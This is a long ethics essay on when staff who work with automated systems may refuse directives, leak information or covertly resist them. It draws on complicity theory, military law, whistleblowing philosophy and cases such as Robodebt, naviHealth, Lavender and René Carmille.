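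*Lepora and Goodin on Complicity* explains that, above that minimum, a person's blame depends on how bad the wrong is, how responsible she is for her part, how much she contributes and how far she shares the wrongdoer's purpose. Her responsibility depends on how freely she acts and how much she knows. Her contribution is greater if it is central to the wrong, close to the harm or hard to reverse. For example, the person who fires the rifle in an assassination is closer to the harm than the person who obtained it. *On Complicity and Compromise by Chiara Lepora and Robert E. Goodin*, a review, also lists essentiality, meaning whether the wrong could have happened without her.

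At naviHealth, an executive who set the target helped plan the denials, and the physician who signed a denial was closest to the harm. A case manager who recommended that denial acted before the physician and only went along with the plan. But she might have spoken to the patient that week, while the physician might not have read her notes, so she could know more about the wrong than someone who contributed more to it.

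Mellema argues in *Complicity and Moral Accountability* (2016) that it is always blameworthy to perform the act that makes someone an accomplice. Lepora and Goodin are less strict, and think that complicity always counts against an act but can sometimes be the right choice. On their view, a case manager may be making the right choice if she recommends some doubtful denials so that she can stay and win extensions for the sickest patients. Her defence is weaker if reviewers reject most of her requests, as Lynch and the other case managers whom STAT interviewed said reviewers did.

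### "Someone else will do it"

If a colleague would recommend the denial in her place, the case manager's contribution is less essential, in Lepora and Goodin's terms. That doesn't make her act involuntary or reduce her knowledge of what she is doing, so at most it lowers her share of the blame.

The claim that refusing changes nothing because a colleague will do the work instead is often only partly true. Suppose nine out of ten colleagues would process a file that a caseworker refused. If she refused 40 such files, about four people would be spared, though any single refusal would probably change nothing. Refused files also take longer, and her manager has to find someone else to process them. A manager who reassigns one file might not look at it, but one who has to reassign 40 is more likely to ask why.

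If a replacement were certain, her refusal would make no difference to the outcome. *Being implicated* considers whether someone can still be to blame for the outcome then. In one example, Adam knowingly dumps toxic solvent in a lake where other people have dumped enough to kill the fish many times over. If a reliable source told the others that the solvent was harmless, we can resent Adam's recklessness but can't really blame him for the dead fish. If everyone knew it was toxic, we can blame each of them for the dead fish, although no one person's solvent made a difference.

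UnitedHealth told the court that thousands of current and former employees had helped decide when to send notices ending coverage. If most knew that particular denials were wrong, none could escape blame by pointing to the others. If most reasonably trusted the predictions, a case manager who knew better would be like Adam among the innocent polluters. She would still be doing something wrong, but it would be harder to hold her responsible for the whole result.

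The objection is stronger if a replacement would make things worse. If a careful case manager resigns and her replacement never asks for extensions, her patients may be worse off. This gives her a reason to keep the job and refuse particular files.

### Manifestly unlawful orders

Military law has the most widely recognised duty to refuse an order. Armies punish disobedience severely, yet since the Nuremberg trials, courts have generally rejected the argument that a soldier isn't guilty of a crime if he was following orders.

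A soldier can't research the law before obeying each order, so many legal systems expect him to refuse only orders that are manifestly unlawful. Under the Rome Statute, the 1998 treaty that created the International Criminal Court, a soldier who commits a war crime can use his orders as a defence only if he was legally obliged to obey, he didn't know the order was unlawful, and it wasn't manifestly unlawful. Under the treaty, orders to commit genocide or crimes against humanity are always manifestly unlawful. American military rules presume that orders are lawful, except for patently illegal ones such as an order to commit a crime.

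The best-known explanation of "manifestly" comes from an Israeli case. In October 1956, border police shot dead nearly 50 residents of the village of Kafr Qasim who were coming home from work, unaware of a curfew imposed that day. A military court convicted several of the police in 1958. The judge wrote that the illegality of a manifestly unlawful order should fly above it like a "black flag", plain to anyone whose heart is not hardened, and that an illegality only a legal expert could spot is not enough.

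This works when the crime is visible in the order itself. The border police could see that the people in front of them were unarmed villagers. A drone operator, however, may receive coordinates and a label identifying a man as a fighter. If a system mislabeled him because of whom he had phoned, the fault lies in the data and the threshold, which the operator can't see, and the order looks the same as it would if the label were right.

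The operator has a duty to refuse if the screen shows a man with a group of children and no plausible military target, but probably not if it shows a man entering a house. The doctrine leaves responsibility for the hidden error with the people who built, tested and approved the system, if anyone can show what they knew. Institutions could exploit this by keeping operators ignorant. Lepora and Goodin's condition about culpable ignorance limits the excuse, because an operator who could easily ask how the system chose a target, and avoids asking, is partly at fault for not knowing. An operator who learns that nobody checks the labels can't treat the next label as reliable.

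The distinction is also useful to civilian staff, though they don't risk a war-crimes trial. A benefits officer with payslips that disprove a debt can see that the notice is wrong, while a case manager who sees only a predicted discharge date can't tell whether it is reasonable.

### A test for refusing

Staff deciding whether to refuse should first consider how serious the likely harm is and whether anyone could reverse it. A late payment can cause hardship, but the agency can make it up the next week. A family that loses its home because the agency wrongly stopped a payment may not get the home back.

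The staff member should then ask how strong her grounds are. She needs a reason she can state to set aside the presumption of obedience. To refuse openly, she needs either a fact or rule that she could show to a sceptical colleague or a clear breach of the law or of a professional standard. The more serious the harm, the less certain she needs to be.

A staff member's contribution matters because people have a special responsibility for what they do themselves. Someone who signs a notice has more reason to refuse than someone who maintains the printer. If she could get the same result by overriding the output, asking for a second opinion or raising a concern, she should do that first, unless the harm would happen before anyone answered.

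Finally, a staff member should consider how refusing would harm other people. A nurse who walks away from a deteriorating patient may do more harm than the directive would have. A refusal that leaves colleagues to cover the work, or holds up a claimant's valid payment along with the doubtful one, needs stronger grounds than one that harms only the institution.

These considerations mostly concern consequences, so they don't settle whether a staff member should refuse when refusing will change nothing. She still has reason not to do harm herself, especially when the harm is grave and her own act would directly cause it.

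#### A bad shift schedule

If scheduling software schedules a hospital porter to finish at 11 p.m. and start again at 7 a.m., he should normally work the shift and challenge the schedule afterwards. He will be tired, and he can predict better than the software how he will cope with a short night, but the harm is usually modest and he can ask to swap or file a grievance. If he doesn't turn up, his colleagues will have to cover and patients may wait for scans.

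The answer changes if the schedule breaks a legal limit on working hours, or if he is too exhausted to move patients safely. He should then tell his manager as early as possible that he can't do the shift, so the hospital has time to find a replacement. Colleagues may suspect his motives because he has a stake in the outcome, but his motives don't change the written schedule or the legal minimum rest period.

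#### A doubtful end-of-care date

An algorithm predicts that a patient will be ready to leave a nursing home after 17 days. On day 16, her case manager learns that she needs another week of intravenous antibiotics and that her family can't give them at home. Leaving could cause a serious infection, and a later refund wouldn't undo the harm. Anyone can check the prescription. The case manager should recommend more care, refuse to recommend ending payment, and ask to speak to the physician reviewer.

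If she only has an impression that the patient is frail, she should ask the nursing home's therapists for details before deciding what to recommend. Many patients want to go home, where they are less likely to catch an infection, so a longer stay isn't always better for them.

If the reviewer ends payment anyway, the staff member might want to refuse to deliver the notice. That could hurt the patient, because the notice explains how to appeal and the deadline is short. It would usually be better to deliver it promptly, tell the family how to appeal and put her disagreement on file. She can still refuse to help make the decision, since that doesn't stop the patient from contesting it.

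#### A plainly unlawful debt notice

A compliance officer is about to approve a debt against a woman, which a system calculated by averaging her income, as Robodebt did. The payslips on file show that she earned nothing in the fortnights when she claimed benefits, so she owes nothing.

The officer can prove the error from documents, and her approval would turn it into a demand for money. If she can cancel the debt, she should. If her supervisor tells her to approve it anyway, she should refuse, because the notice could seriously harm the woman and refusing hardly burdens anyone else. The officer can do the rest of her work as usual.

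She is less certain about files with no payslips. If she has read legal advice that averaging can't prove a debt, she has good grounds to refuse those too. If a court or an independent watchdog had found the method lawful, she could reasonably defer to that finding but still refuse to approve debts that the documents disprove.

### When refusal becomes a duty

Staff may refuse in more cases than they must. They have a duty to refuse when the harm would be grave, the grounds are clear enough that a reasonable colleague would accept them, their own act would help cause the harm, no less drastic step would prevent it in time, and refusing wouldn't put somebody else in comparable danger. The false debt and the order to fire on villagers meet these conditions. The case of the patient on antibiotics probably does too, at least as far as the recommendation is concerned. Someone whose refusal rests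 only on personal conscience may feel bound to refuse, but colleagues who don't share the conviction have no such duty.

Personal risk can excuse someone who fails in this duty. The act is still wrong, but we should blame the person less, or not at all, because we couldn't fairly expect most people to do better in that position. A case manager whose family depends on her health insurance has a better excuse than one with savings and another job offer. More serious harm also requires a stronger excuse. Fear of a poor performance review might excuse sending a letter with an error that the recipient can easily get corrected, but it wouldn't excuse knowingly sending a sick woman home without treatment.

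Courts have held that even a threat of death does not always fully excuse obeying an order to kill. Dražen Erdemović, a soldier in the Bosnian Serb army, helped shoot prisoners near Srebrenica in 1995 and said that his commanders would have killed him if he had refused. In 1997 the appeals judges of the war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia ruled, by three votes to two, that duress was not a complete defence for killing innocent people, though it could reduce the sentence. The dissenting judges thought it could be a defence if the victims would have died anyway. Almost no one who works with an automated decision system faces a choice like his, but the ruling suggests that fear of losing a job can't fully excuse knowingly causing someone's death.

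An employee who can't risk refusing can often do something safer. She can record a fact the system missed, ask for the instruction in writing, or tell the patient how to appeal. Her fear of dismissal may excuse her for carrying out the directive, but not for leaving a fact out of the file when she could safely have recorded it. Legal protection for refusal, where it exists, reduces the risk and so weakens the excuse. Managers who make refusal dangerous by disciplining staff who miss a target take on much of the blame that the excuse removes from those staff.

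## When may staff leak information about a system?

A benefits officer who refuses to approve a false debt protects only the person who would have been charged. If the system's method is faulty, other officers will go on approving false debts until someone with power over the system stops them. She can usually tell her managers, and sometimes a regulator, without breaching any duty of confidence. A leak goes outside those channels and needs more justification. By leaking, she overrides her institution's decision about what to keep private, may expose people who did nothing wrong, and can't take the information back if she is wrong.

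Philosophers mostly discuss leaks as a kind of whistleblowing. Oxford University Press' *Whistleblowing* defines a whistleblower as a member of an organisation who, to stop what she justifiably believes to be serious wrongdoing, passes on information about it to someone she isn't authorised to contact.

### Preventing harm

The most widely taught conditions for whistleblowing come from the American philosopher Richard De George, who developed them partly from the case of the Ford Pinto, a car whose fuel tank could rupture in a rear collision. In Ethics Sage's summary, De George thought an employee may go public if her company will do serious and considerable harm and she has told her immediate supervisor and then, if he did nothing, gone up the hierarchy as far as the board. He thought she must go public if she also has good reason to think that publicity would work and be worth the risk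 to her, and has documents that, as The Ethics Centre puts it, would convince a reasonable, impartial observer.

Disclosure becomes a duty at that point because De George's theory is based on preventing harm. An employee with weak evidence might lose her job without preventing any harm, so he left the choice to her.

Colleen Taylor, the Robodebt compliance officer, had evidence from her files and had taken her objection to the head of her department. De George would probably have permitted her to go to the press, but it is less clear that he would have required it, because press coverage had already paused the online system without ending the averaging.

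Requiring staff to try internal channels before leaking makes sense when managers might know something the employee doesn't, or could fix the fault sooner than a leak would. It makes less sense if the harm will happen before managers answer, or if the employee can only tell the people who ordered the practice.

### Avoiding complicity

The philosopher Michael Davis argued in 1996 that De George had misdescribed whistleblowers by treating them like passers-by who could rescue someone. We don't usually expect passers-by to make large sacrifices, yet whistleblowers often lose their careers. Some of the wrongs they expose, such as lying to the public, may cause no injury. Whistleblowers also often fail to prevent the harm. Roger Boisjoly, an engineer who had warned against launching the space shuttle Challenger, testified about it only after it had broken apart.

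Davis thought insiders had a different reason to speak, namely that their own work contributed to the wrong. In *Speaking Truth to Power?*, Jing summarises Davis's view as a duty for members to disclose their organisation's wrongdoing if doing so lets them avoid complicity in it. De George's defenders reply that Davis misread both the theory and cases such as Challenger.

The two theories differ in what they require of the naviHealth case managers, who faced pressure to end patients' care on a predicted date. On Davis's view, a case manager who had recommended questionable denials would have a duty to speak out, even if she doubted that anyone would listen. A hospital clerk who had only heard about the target would have no such duty on Davis's view, but might have one on De George's if she had good evidence.

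Complicity alone doesn't explain why someone should speak out instead of resigning, since a case manager who resigns stops making recommendations. But if an engineer sets a harmful threshold and then resigns, the threshold keeps affecting people. Davis's theory covers her well because it concerns what her work will do if she says nothing.

### Disclosure as part of the job

The political philosophers Ceva and Bocchiola, in *Is Whistleblowing a Duty?*, argue that disclosure is a duty if it belongs to an institution's ordinary practice of accountability, but not if we understand it as an individual act of dissent, however praiseworthy. On their account, people in an organisation depend on one another to perform their roles properly, so when one of them does wrong, the whole organisation fails. A colleague who reports the wrong helps the organisation correct itself.

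*Theories of whistleblowing* (Ceva and Bocchiola, 2019) suggests combining this view with the view that disclosure is an extraordinary act of last resort. The combination suits staff who work with automated systems. If an officer finds that averaging has produced a false debt and reports it through an official channel, she is doing her job, and the institution should treat her report as routine. Going to a newspaper would be exceptional and would need its own justification.

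Jing objects that this account suits organisations that are already fairly open, but not intelligence agencies, whose work requires secrecy. *Whistleblowing and complicity in normative theorizing on political corruption*, a critique of a closely related theory, objects that some officeholders have more power than others to counteract a wrong, and so more responsibility for it. An engineer who can see error rates for thousands of claimants therefore has a stronger duty to report than a clerk who has read out one odd letter.

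### Government secrets

Leaking classified information also breaks laws that a democratic government made. Delmas (2015), in *The Ethics of Government Whistleblowing*, considers several explanations of why this is wrong. One is that leakers may have promised to keep secrets, but whether a promise is binding depends on its content. Another is that leaking seems unpatriotic, though some people leak out of patriotism. A third is that leaks may endanger national security, but governments often exaggerate the danger. American officials said that publishing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, would endanger troops, and no evidence later confirmed this.

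Delmas concludes that such leaks are a form of "political vigilantism". In a democracy, citizens decide collectively how to allocate power, including the power to keep secrets. A leaker breaches that secrecy to challenge how the state uses its power, so she makes a decision that belongs to all citizens.

The leaker can still be justified if the state is hiding serious wrongdoing, or a programme that the public ought to know about and debate. She should generally try lawful routes first, unless there is reason to think they would be useless, and take serious precautions to minimise harm. Delmas treats these conditions as constraints that apply other things being equal, not as a complete test.

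Her condition on what staff may leak about is broader than De George's, because the programme need not be illegal or even harmful. Even an accurate secret risk score could qualify if it affected people's liberty or income. Taken literally, though, the condition could cover almost any government software, since the public could usefully debate most of it. It is more plausible if we limit it to systems with serious power over people.

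The political theorist Rahul Sagar is more worried about the leakers. In his 2013 book *Secrets and Leaks*, he argues that citizens have to rely on leaks because courts and legislators can't discover most abuses of secrecy for themselves. But he writes that the people who disclose and publish secrets "are neither elected by the people nor appointed by their representatives" (quoted in Manosevitz's review of the book, also titled *Secrets and Leaks*).

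In the review *Secrets and Leaks*, Aftergood (2014) reports that Sagar thinks a leak is justified if it reveals an abuse of public authority, rests on clear and convincing evidence, poses no disproportionate threat to public safety, is as limited as possible, and is made publicly. Sagar would let leakers stay anonymous if they reveal gross wrongdoing. In *Live and Let Leak*, Shafer (2014) reports that Sagar would keep even justified leaks illegal, because no official can be certain which disclosures will serve the public.

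Sagar and Delmas disagree most about whether leakers should identify themselves. If the public knows who a leaker is, it can judge her motives, and someone who expects to answer for a leak will probably think harder before making it. But the threat of punishment deters people with families to support, who may have better judgement than those willing to take the risk. Delmas doesn't require leakers to accept punishment, and she defends Edward Snowden, who revealed mass surveillance by the US National Security Agency and then fled. Thomas Drake, who worked at the same agency, had complained to his superiors, two inspectors general and congressional committees. He later gave unclassified documents to a newspaper. Prosecutors charged him under the Espionage Act but dropped those charges just before the trial. Delmas thinks Snowden had good reason to expect similar treatment.

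Aftergood, who campaigns for less government secrecy, replies that lawful routes work better than Sagar thinks. Between 1996 and 2012, a panel that reviewed classification decisions completely overturned 27% of those it considered and partly overturned another 41%. Such a panel can help someone who wants a particular document released, but it does little for people who don't know that a system exists.

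### What is different about algorithms

An engineer in the Pinto case could point to the fuel tank, but the harm an automated system does may show only across thousands of decisions, of which each member of staff sees a few. Suppose an officer checks 20 debts and finds that four are false. If her files were a random sample, the true error rate could plausibly be anywhere from 6% to 44%. They probably aren't random, because claimants with payslips are more likely to complain. If ten officers each checked 20 random files and found 40 false debts in total, the plausible range would narrow to 15–26%.

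Discrimination is even harder for one officer to see. A system might flag 10% of one ethnic group and 5% of another when both commit fraud equally often. If officers receive only the flagged files, they don't know how many people in each group the system didn't flag, so they can't calculate either rate. An engineer could compare the rates quickly, but might not know that a flag stops a family's payments. An officer and an engineer may need to share what they know before either has good evidence, and sharing it may be an unauthorised disclosure.

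The evidence can also look innocent. An instruction to flag everyone who scores above 70 means little until we know how many people that covers, how many of them are flagged wrongly and what happens to them. Suppose a threshold of 80 flags 1,000 people, 200 of them wrongly, and a threshold of 70 flags 3,000 people, 1,500 of them wrongly. Lowering the threshold finds 700 more real cases and adds 1,300 false accusations. If a manager had these figures and chose 70, the short message giving that instruction could be the best evidence of wrongdoing in the institution. Carelessly labelled training data can matter in the same way.

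Publishing everything about a system can also do harm. Training data may contain thousands of people's medical or financial records. If an agency checks every claim above €1,000 and the rule becomes public, dishonest claimants can ask for €990.

Institutions can overuse the argument that disclosure helps people cheat. Publishing the Dutch risk model's use of nationality, for example, would have helped hardly anyone cheat, since people can't easily change their nationality. Delmas notes that the US government refuses to reveal the criteria for its terrorist watch lists, though the lists wrongly flag many people, including children who share a suspect's name. Even if the criteria had to stay secret, the government could publish how often the lists are wrong.

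### What to disclose, and to whom

A person who leaks should disclose only the information a recipient needs to check the claim and act on it. *A justification of whistleblowing* asks whistleblowers to meet standards of informativeness, truthfulness and evidence, and to have the right intent. To be truthful, the officer with 20 files should say that four of the 20 debts she checked were false, not that a fifth of all debts are. She should also explain how she chose the files.

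The kinds of evidence differ in what they can show and in the harm that publishing them could do.

| Evidence | What it can show | Main risk if published | Suitable recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written instruction or target | What managers told staff to do | Exposes junior staff who are named | Regulator, or the press after editing |
| Error rates or a test report | How often the system is wrong, and for whom | Usually small | Regulator or the press |
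| Individual case files | That particular decisions were wrong | Exposes claimants or patients | Regulator; the press only with names removed or consent |
| Threshold and list of factors | Whom the system singles out | Helps people avoid detection | Regulator or auditor; publish only what people can't exploit |
| Training data | Whether the examples were wrong or biased | Exposes many people's records | Auditor with secure access |
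| Source code | How the system calculates its output | Helps people cheat, and few readers can check it | Auditor |

STAT's investigation of naviHealth relied on the items at the top of the table. Readers could understand the internal documents about the company's length-of-stay target without seeing the source code.

*Whistleblowing and the machine* (Slavkovik, Yu and colleagues, 2026) proposes that AI systems reporting wrongdoing by the companies that make them should go first to internal compliance staff, then to an independent auditor, then to a regulator. Urgent reports can skip the compliance staff. The same order is sensible for people, but each recipient must be able to check the information. The Commonwealth Ombudsman had the power to ask whether Robodebt was lawful and still accepted a false explanation, so a leaker should include the document or figure that would contradict the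 explanation she expects the organisation to give.

Staff may go to the press if those recipients are missing, controlled by the people responsible, or have already failed. *Failing Institutions, Whistle-Blowing, and the Role of the News Media* (Ceva and Mokrosinska, 2022) reports that many philosophers accept roughly this rule. The paper denies that the press has a special mandate to receive leaks, because the public never appointed it and most news organisations are private businesses. Whether a newsroom is the best recipient depends on what it can do in each case. A reporter who can interview claimants may still need a statistician to check an error rate.

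### The Lavender disclosures

On 3 April 2024 the Israeli-Palestinian online magazine +972 and its Hebrew-language partner Local Call published *Lavender*, an investigation by the journalist Yuval Abraham (2024). It reported that the Israeli army had used an AI system of that name to mark tens of thousands of people in Gaza as suspects for assassination. According to Progressive Hub, Abraham's sources were six intelligence officers who had served in the war and worked directly with AI-generated targets.

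According to Fortune (2024), the officers said Lavender gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 based on how many characteristics they matched, using data that included some civil defence workers. People with high scores became potential targets, and at one point the list had up to 37,000 names. The officers said the army knew the system was only 90% accurate at identifying militants, a figure that reportedly came from checking a random sample of several hundred. If that rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 people on it were not militants.

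According to the passage that Longreads (2024) quotes, the army let officers adopt the lists early in the war without checking why the system had chosen someone or examining the raw intelligence. One source said officers typically spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing, to make sure the target was a man. Such a check would catch few errors. If ten people on a list of 100 were not militants and one of the ten was a woman, the check would leave the other nine on the list.

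The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024) reports that the army confirmed its intelligence officers used AI, but said that the data was only advisory and that people made the key decisions. The army told The Guardian that Lavender was a database for cross-referencing intelligence and denied using AI to identify militants. That statement contradicts the officers' account of what the system did, but not necessarily their account of who approved the strikes. +972 Magazine later wrote that Israel was not relying on fully autonomous weapons, and people may have made every decision while spending 20 seconds on each.

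The article changed the public debate, but it is hard to point to any resulting change in the army's procedures. Two days after it appeared, the United Nations Secretary-General said he was deeply troubled by reports that Israel was using AI to choose targets. The officers were describing the early weeks of the war, about six months earlier, so the article came too late to save people already killed on the basis of a 20-second check.

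A later disclosure had a more definite effect. In August 2025 The Guardian, +972 and Local Call reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli intelligence unit, was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud. The next month Microsoft, which could act without the army's agreement, cut off some of its services to the unit.

De George's theory only partly supports the officers. The harm they described was extremely serious, but the published accounts don't establish that they had exhausted the army's internal channels. They also had little reason to expect that publicity would stop the strikes, so De George would probably not have required them to speak. Davis's theory gives officers who had approved targets a stronger reason to speak, although they could no longer avoid complicity in the earlier strikes. His theory fits best if the officers expected the army to go on using their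 work or the same methods.

Ceva and Bocchiola would first ask whether the officers had a working practice inside the army for reporting a 10% error rate to someone who could change the procedure. If the army knew the rate and approved the lists anyway, an internal report that only repeated it would have achieved little. Jing's doubt about secretive organisations is strongest in a case like this, and the officers' leak is easier to defend as a last resort than as an ordinary duty of office.

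Delmas's theory supports the officers more clearly. Citizens ought to know and debate how far an army relies on software when it chooses whom to kill, even if the practice is lawful. Her democratic objection to leaking is also weaker than usual here, because the people Lavender scored had no vote in the state that scored them. It is again uncertain whether the officers tried lawful routes. As for minimising harm, they described the system without publishing its code or the list of names, though Delmas urges particular care during military operations. Militants might have changed their habits if they had learned what raised a score, but the commander of Unit 8200 had already given examples, such as changing phones often, in a 2021 book published under a pen name.

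Sagar's conditions are the hardest for the officers to meet. The officers limited what they disclosed, and the practice they described would be an abuse of authority if their account is accurate. But they remained anonymous, and Fortune could not verify what they said. Sagar would excuse the anonymity if they revealed gross wrongdoing, and bombing people's homes after a 20-second check, knowing that about one target in ten was wrong, would surely qualify. He also requires clear and convincing evidence. Six first-hand accounts are much better evidence than one, but readers still had to weigh the officers' word against the army's.

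On balance the officers were justified in speaking, because the alleged harm was grave and irreversible and they disclosed little that could endanger anyone. Leaking the results of the accuracy check and the order approving the lists would have made their case much stronger. An editor could have removed names and operational details from both, and a parliamentary committee or military prosecutor could then have asked the army for the originals.

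## Can covert subversion be justified?

Staff who think neither refusing nor leaking would help sometimes pretend to comply with a directive while keeping it from taking effect. They have strong reasons to hide this, so there are few good studies of it. Most of the behavior researchers have observed is milder than sabotage, and much of it has little to do with protecting the public.

### What researchers have seen

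*Technologies of Crime Prediction* (Brayne and Christin, 2020) reports on fieldwork in a large American police department and a midsized criminal court, both of which had introduced software to predict crime or reoffending. Staff in both were slow to use the software and obscured the data it relied on, because they feared it would devalue their experience and help managers to watch them. Police officers were under more direct pressure to use it, while legal professionals could ignore it without consequences. Brayne and Christin conclude that such software moves discretion to less visible parts of the organisation, where it is harder to hold anyone to account.

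The Intercept (2021) describes Brayne riding with an officer who typed in his location by hand so that the car's tracker wouldn't register it. He explained that the union opposed tracking officers. He objected to being watched himself, not to what the department's software did to the people it singled out.

Sandhu and Fussey (2020), in *The ‘uberization of policing’?*, found that many British police officers involved in trials of predictive software knew about errors and biases in its input data. This made them sceptical of it, and a few were reluctant to use it as instructed.

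Since July 2020, an automated risk score has prompted Pennsylvania judges to seek more information about some defendants before sentencing. Pruss (2023), in *Ghosting the Machine*, interviewed 15 judges and found that only two regularly consulted the prompt. Neither could recall it affecting a decision. The most common reason for ignoring it was that judges found it useless, partly because the state's sentencing commission had removed the scores from their view after years of public criticism. Several didn't know where the prompt appeared on the form. One didn't believe the county had such a tool and phoned a supervising judge during the interview.

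The judges were free to ignore the prompt, so this was closer to an unrecorded override than to subversion. But because nobody wrote down a reason, the commission's figures showed only that judges weren't ordering more reports, and it took interviews to find out why.

Hidden discretion can also be used to withhold help. In *When the State Meets the Street*, the political theorist Zacka (2017) describes eight months as a volunteer receptionist at an American antipoverty agency. On his first morning he told an angry client that he was "just doing my job" and believed he could do nothing else. That afternoon a case manager told him to send her anyone without an appointment who he thought needed to see her. He realised he now had some power over who got help and could hide it by repeating the same phrase. An official can favour a claimant she likes or turn away one she doesn't, and either decision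 will look like routine.

The closest evidence on covert subversion comes from Kayas and Zamani's *Managerial resistance to digital workplace surveillance in a local government authority* (2026). They interviewed 26 managers at a British council with more than 10,000 employees and watched some of their meetings. The council's software monitored performance and flagged staff who fell behind. Some managers responded to the flags by adding true information, such as a bereavement or a computer fault. Others omitted, delayed or changed figures, usually without telling anyone.

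The managers gave two kinds of reason. The software missed a lot of real work, such as covering for a sick colleague, and they thought it unfair to penalise people for its omissions. They also worried about how senior staff would judge them as managers. Some admitted that an appeal to ethics could be a convenient excuse for avoiding requirements they disliked. Most kept quiet because they thought open challenge was unsafe, or had seen it fail. When one manager tried at a meeting to explain a drop in performance, the discussion moved on without a response, though another who bluntly criticised a system that kept crashing did get an answer.

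The managers' staff escaped some unfair criticism, but the council was left with gaps in its reporting and less reliable records. How much protection an employee had depended on her manager. One manager feared that altering the data would make it harder to hold other people to account, and another worried about "adding noise to an already broken system". These accounts come from one council, mostly in the managers' own words, and people who had altered records for worse reasons would have been less likely to say so.

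### Objections to secrecy

A hidden correction helps one person but leaves the fault in the system. Suppose ten officers each handle 100 claims, and the system wrongly flags five in every 100. If six officers each notice four of their five errors and quietly fix them, they spare 24 people and leave 26 wrongly flagged. A manager who relies on complaints can then find at most 26 of the 50 errors, so the system appears to make about half as many mistakes as it does. Any of the 26 who complain will face an agency with more reason to disbelieve them. If the officers had recorded these corrections as overrides, they would have spared the same 24 people and the manager would have known about all 24 errors.

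Secrecy also prevents anyone from correcting the officer if she is wrong about the system, as most of the bail judges were when they overrode theirs. Pruss cites research on a sentencing tool in Virginia which found that judges gave Black defendants harsher sentences than other defendants with the same risk score. The researchers could detect this because they had both the scores and the sentences. If the judges had been able to alter the scores, the disparity might have looked like a difference in risk.

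Altered records can harm people outside the dispute. If a caseworker exaggerates a family's needs so that a housing system moves them up the list, another family waits longer without learning why. A caseworker who openly declined to use the system wouldn't secretly push anyone down the list.

The political objection is that an official who secretly frustrates a lawful policy substitutes her will for that of the elected government. Unlike a citizen who evades a law, she is using powers the public gave her for another purpose. Jennifer Nou's *Civil Servant Disobedience* (2019) draws on the tradition of civil disobedience to discuss officials who openly defy their superiors. Unlike covert subversion, open defiance at least lets superiors discipline the official, courts review what she did and voters take a view.

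In *The Ethics of Dissent* (2006), the political scientist Rosemary O'Leary uses the term "guerrilla government" for career officials who work against their superiors' wishes, usually without going public. Her best-known case concerns federal employees in Nevada who secretly worked to get water for dying wetlands. O'Leary doesn't think such people are all heroes or all villains, and she expects every large agency to have some. Outsiders have trouble telling them apart, because an official who opposes protecting wetlands, or who thinks migrants shouldn't receive benefits, can use the same methods. Anyone who defends covert subversion as a general practice has to accept it from officials whose politics are the opposite of their own.

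### Rawls and publicity

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), the philosopher John Rawls defined civil disobedience as a public, nonviolent and conscientious act against the law, usually meant to change a law or policy. The protester appeals to the majority's sense of justice, so she has to act openly, and she accepts the penalty to show her respect for the law as a whole. Rawls also thought that people should be able to acknowledge principles of justice to one another in public. Covert subversion is hard to justify by this standard because it works only while managers believe something false.

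But Rawls didn't condemn all secret disobedience. He called it "conscientious evasion", and his example was people who secretly broke laws requiring the return of escaped slaves. He meant his conditions for civil disobedience to apply in a nearly just society, where appeals to fellow citizens have some chance of success. He accepted that other forms of resistance could be justified where such appeals had no chance.

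In a 1999 article on democratic secrecy, Dennis Thompson argued that a government may keep a secret only if the reasons for allowing that kind of secret have been defended in public. We can apply the same test to officials who secretly subvert directives. After reflection, the public could accept a rule that lets officials secretly hide people from a persecutor, but it couldn't reasonably accept one that lets them alter any record they consider unfair, because nobody could then rely on the records.

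### The argument for secrecy

Open refusal may remove the only person who would have helped those affected. A manager can replace an official who refuses to process a list, and the replacement may finish it within days. An official who stays and works slowly can delay it for months. The usual reply is that refusal still slows the institution down and may prompt it to reconsider, but this assumes that the institution is capable of reconsidering.

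Openness can also expose the people the official wants to protect. If a clerk refuses to enter certain families in a register of an ethnic minority and gives her reasons, she tells her superiors which families to look for. Secrecy is then part of protecting the families, whereas in the British council it mainly protected the managers.

Candice Delmas, whose work on government leaks requires the leaker to minimise harm, defends some covert resistance in *A Duty to Resist* (2018). She calls it uncivil disobedience, a category that includes secret, evasive and sometimes forceful acts that don't fit Rawls's model of civil disobedience. She argues that the usual reasons for obeying the law, such as a duty to support justice or to rescue people in danger, can also require people to break it. People who hid escaped slaves, for example, were rescuing them rather than protesting, and acting publicly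 would have defeated the purpose.

Her argument is easier to accept for private citizens than for officials, who have agreed to apply rules they may dislike. But that agreement doesn't cover identifying people for persecution, though it still gives officials a reason to keep honest records about everything else.

### René Carmille

René Carmille was a senior French army auditor and an expert on punch-card machines, which sorted and counted records stored as holes in cards. After France's defeat in 1940, he set up a demographic service for the Vichy government, which collaborated with the German occupiers. His service became the national statistics service in 1941. That year it ran a census of working people in the part of France the Germans hadn't yet occupied. Question 11 asked whether the person was of the "Jewish race".

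In *IBM and the Holocaust* (2001), the journalist Edwin Black writes that Carmille's staff never punched the answers to question 11 into the cards, and that Carmille deliberately delayed work that would have helped identify Jews. Carmille was also secretly using the service's files to prepare for remobilising the French army. German security police arrested him in Lyon in February 1944, and he died in Dachau in January 1945. Few people dispute that he took part in the Resistance.

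Historians dispute whether René Carmille sabotaged the identification of Jews and whether it made much difference. His service had also worked on a separate census of Jews in 1941, and the identity numbers it devised were used in Algeria with codes that set Jews apart from other residents. The service's slow work is weak evidence of sabotage, because a new service short of machines and trained staff would have been slow anyway. His defenders, who included his son Robert, saw his cooperation as cover. Others see an administrator who wanted to register the whole population and whose resistance was mainly military.

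The effect is just as uncertain. Black contrasts France, where about a quarter of the Jewish population was killed, with the Netherlands, where a civil servant had built an efficient registration system and about three-quarters were killed. Historians give many other reasons for the difference, including France's size, its unoccupied zone, Vichy's greater reluctance to hand over French citizens and help from neighbours. The Paris police organised the round-ups without needing Carmille's machines, using a card index they had compiled largely by hand from an earlier census.

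If Black is right, Carmille's secrecy was justified. Had he refused openly, he could have expected to lose his post, and perhaps his life, while someone else punched the cards. He had no free press, independent court or election to turn to. Leaving a column blank endangered nobody who relied on the data for a legitimate purpose.

Even so, anyone who plans to obstruct a system from inside has to help run it first. Carmille helped build a population registry, and if he had been arrested in 1941, a more obedient successor would have inherited the machines and the completed forms. Someone in his position has to be fairly confident of doing more to obstruct the system than to build it, and people who like their work and want to keep their jobs will find that easy to believe. Historians still can't settle what he intended, because successful sabotage leaves the same evidence as slow administration.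 Secrecy may have protected people in 1941, but it also makes it impossible to credit or blame him with confidence.

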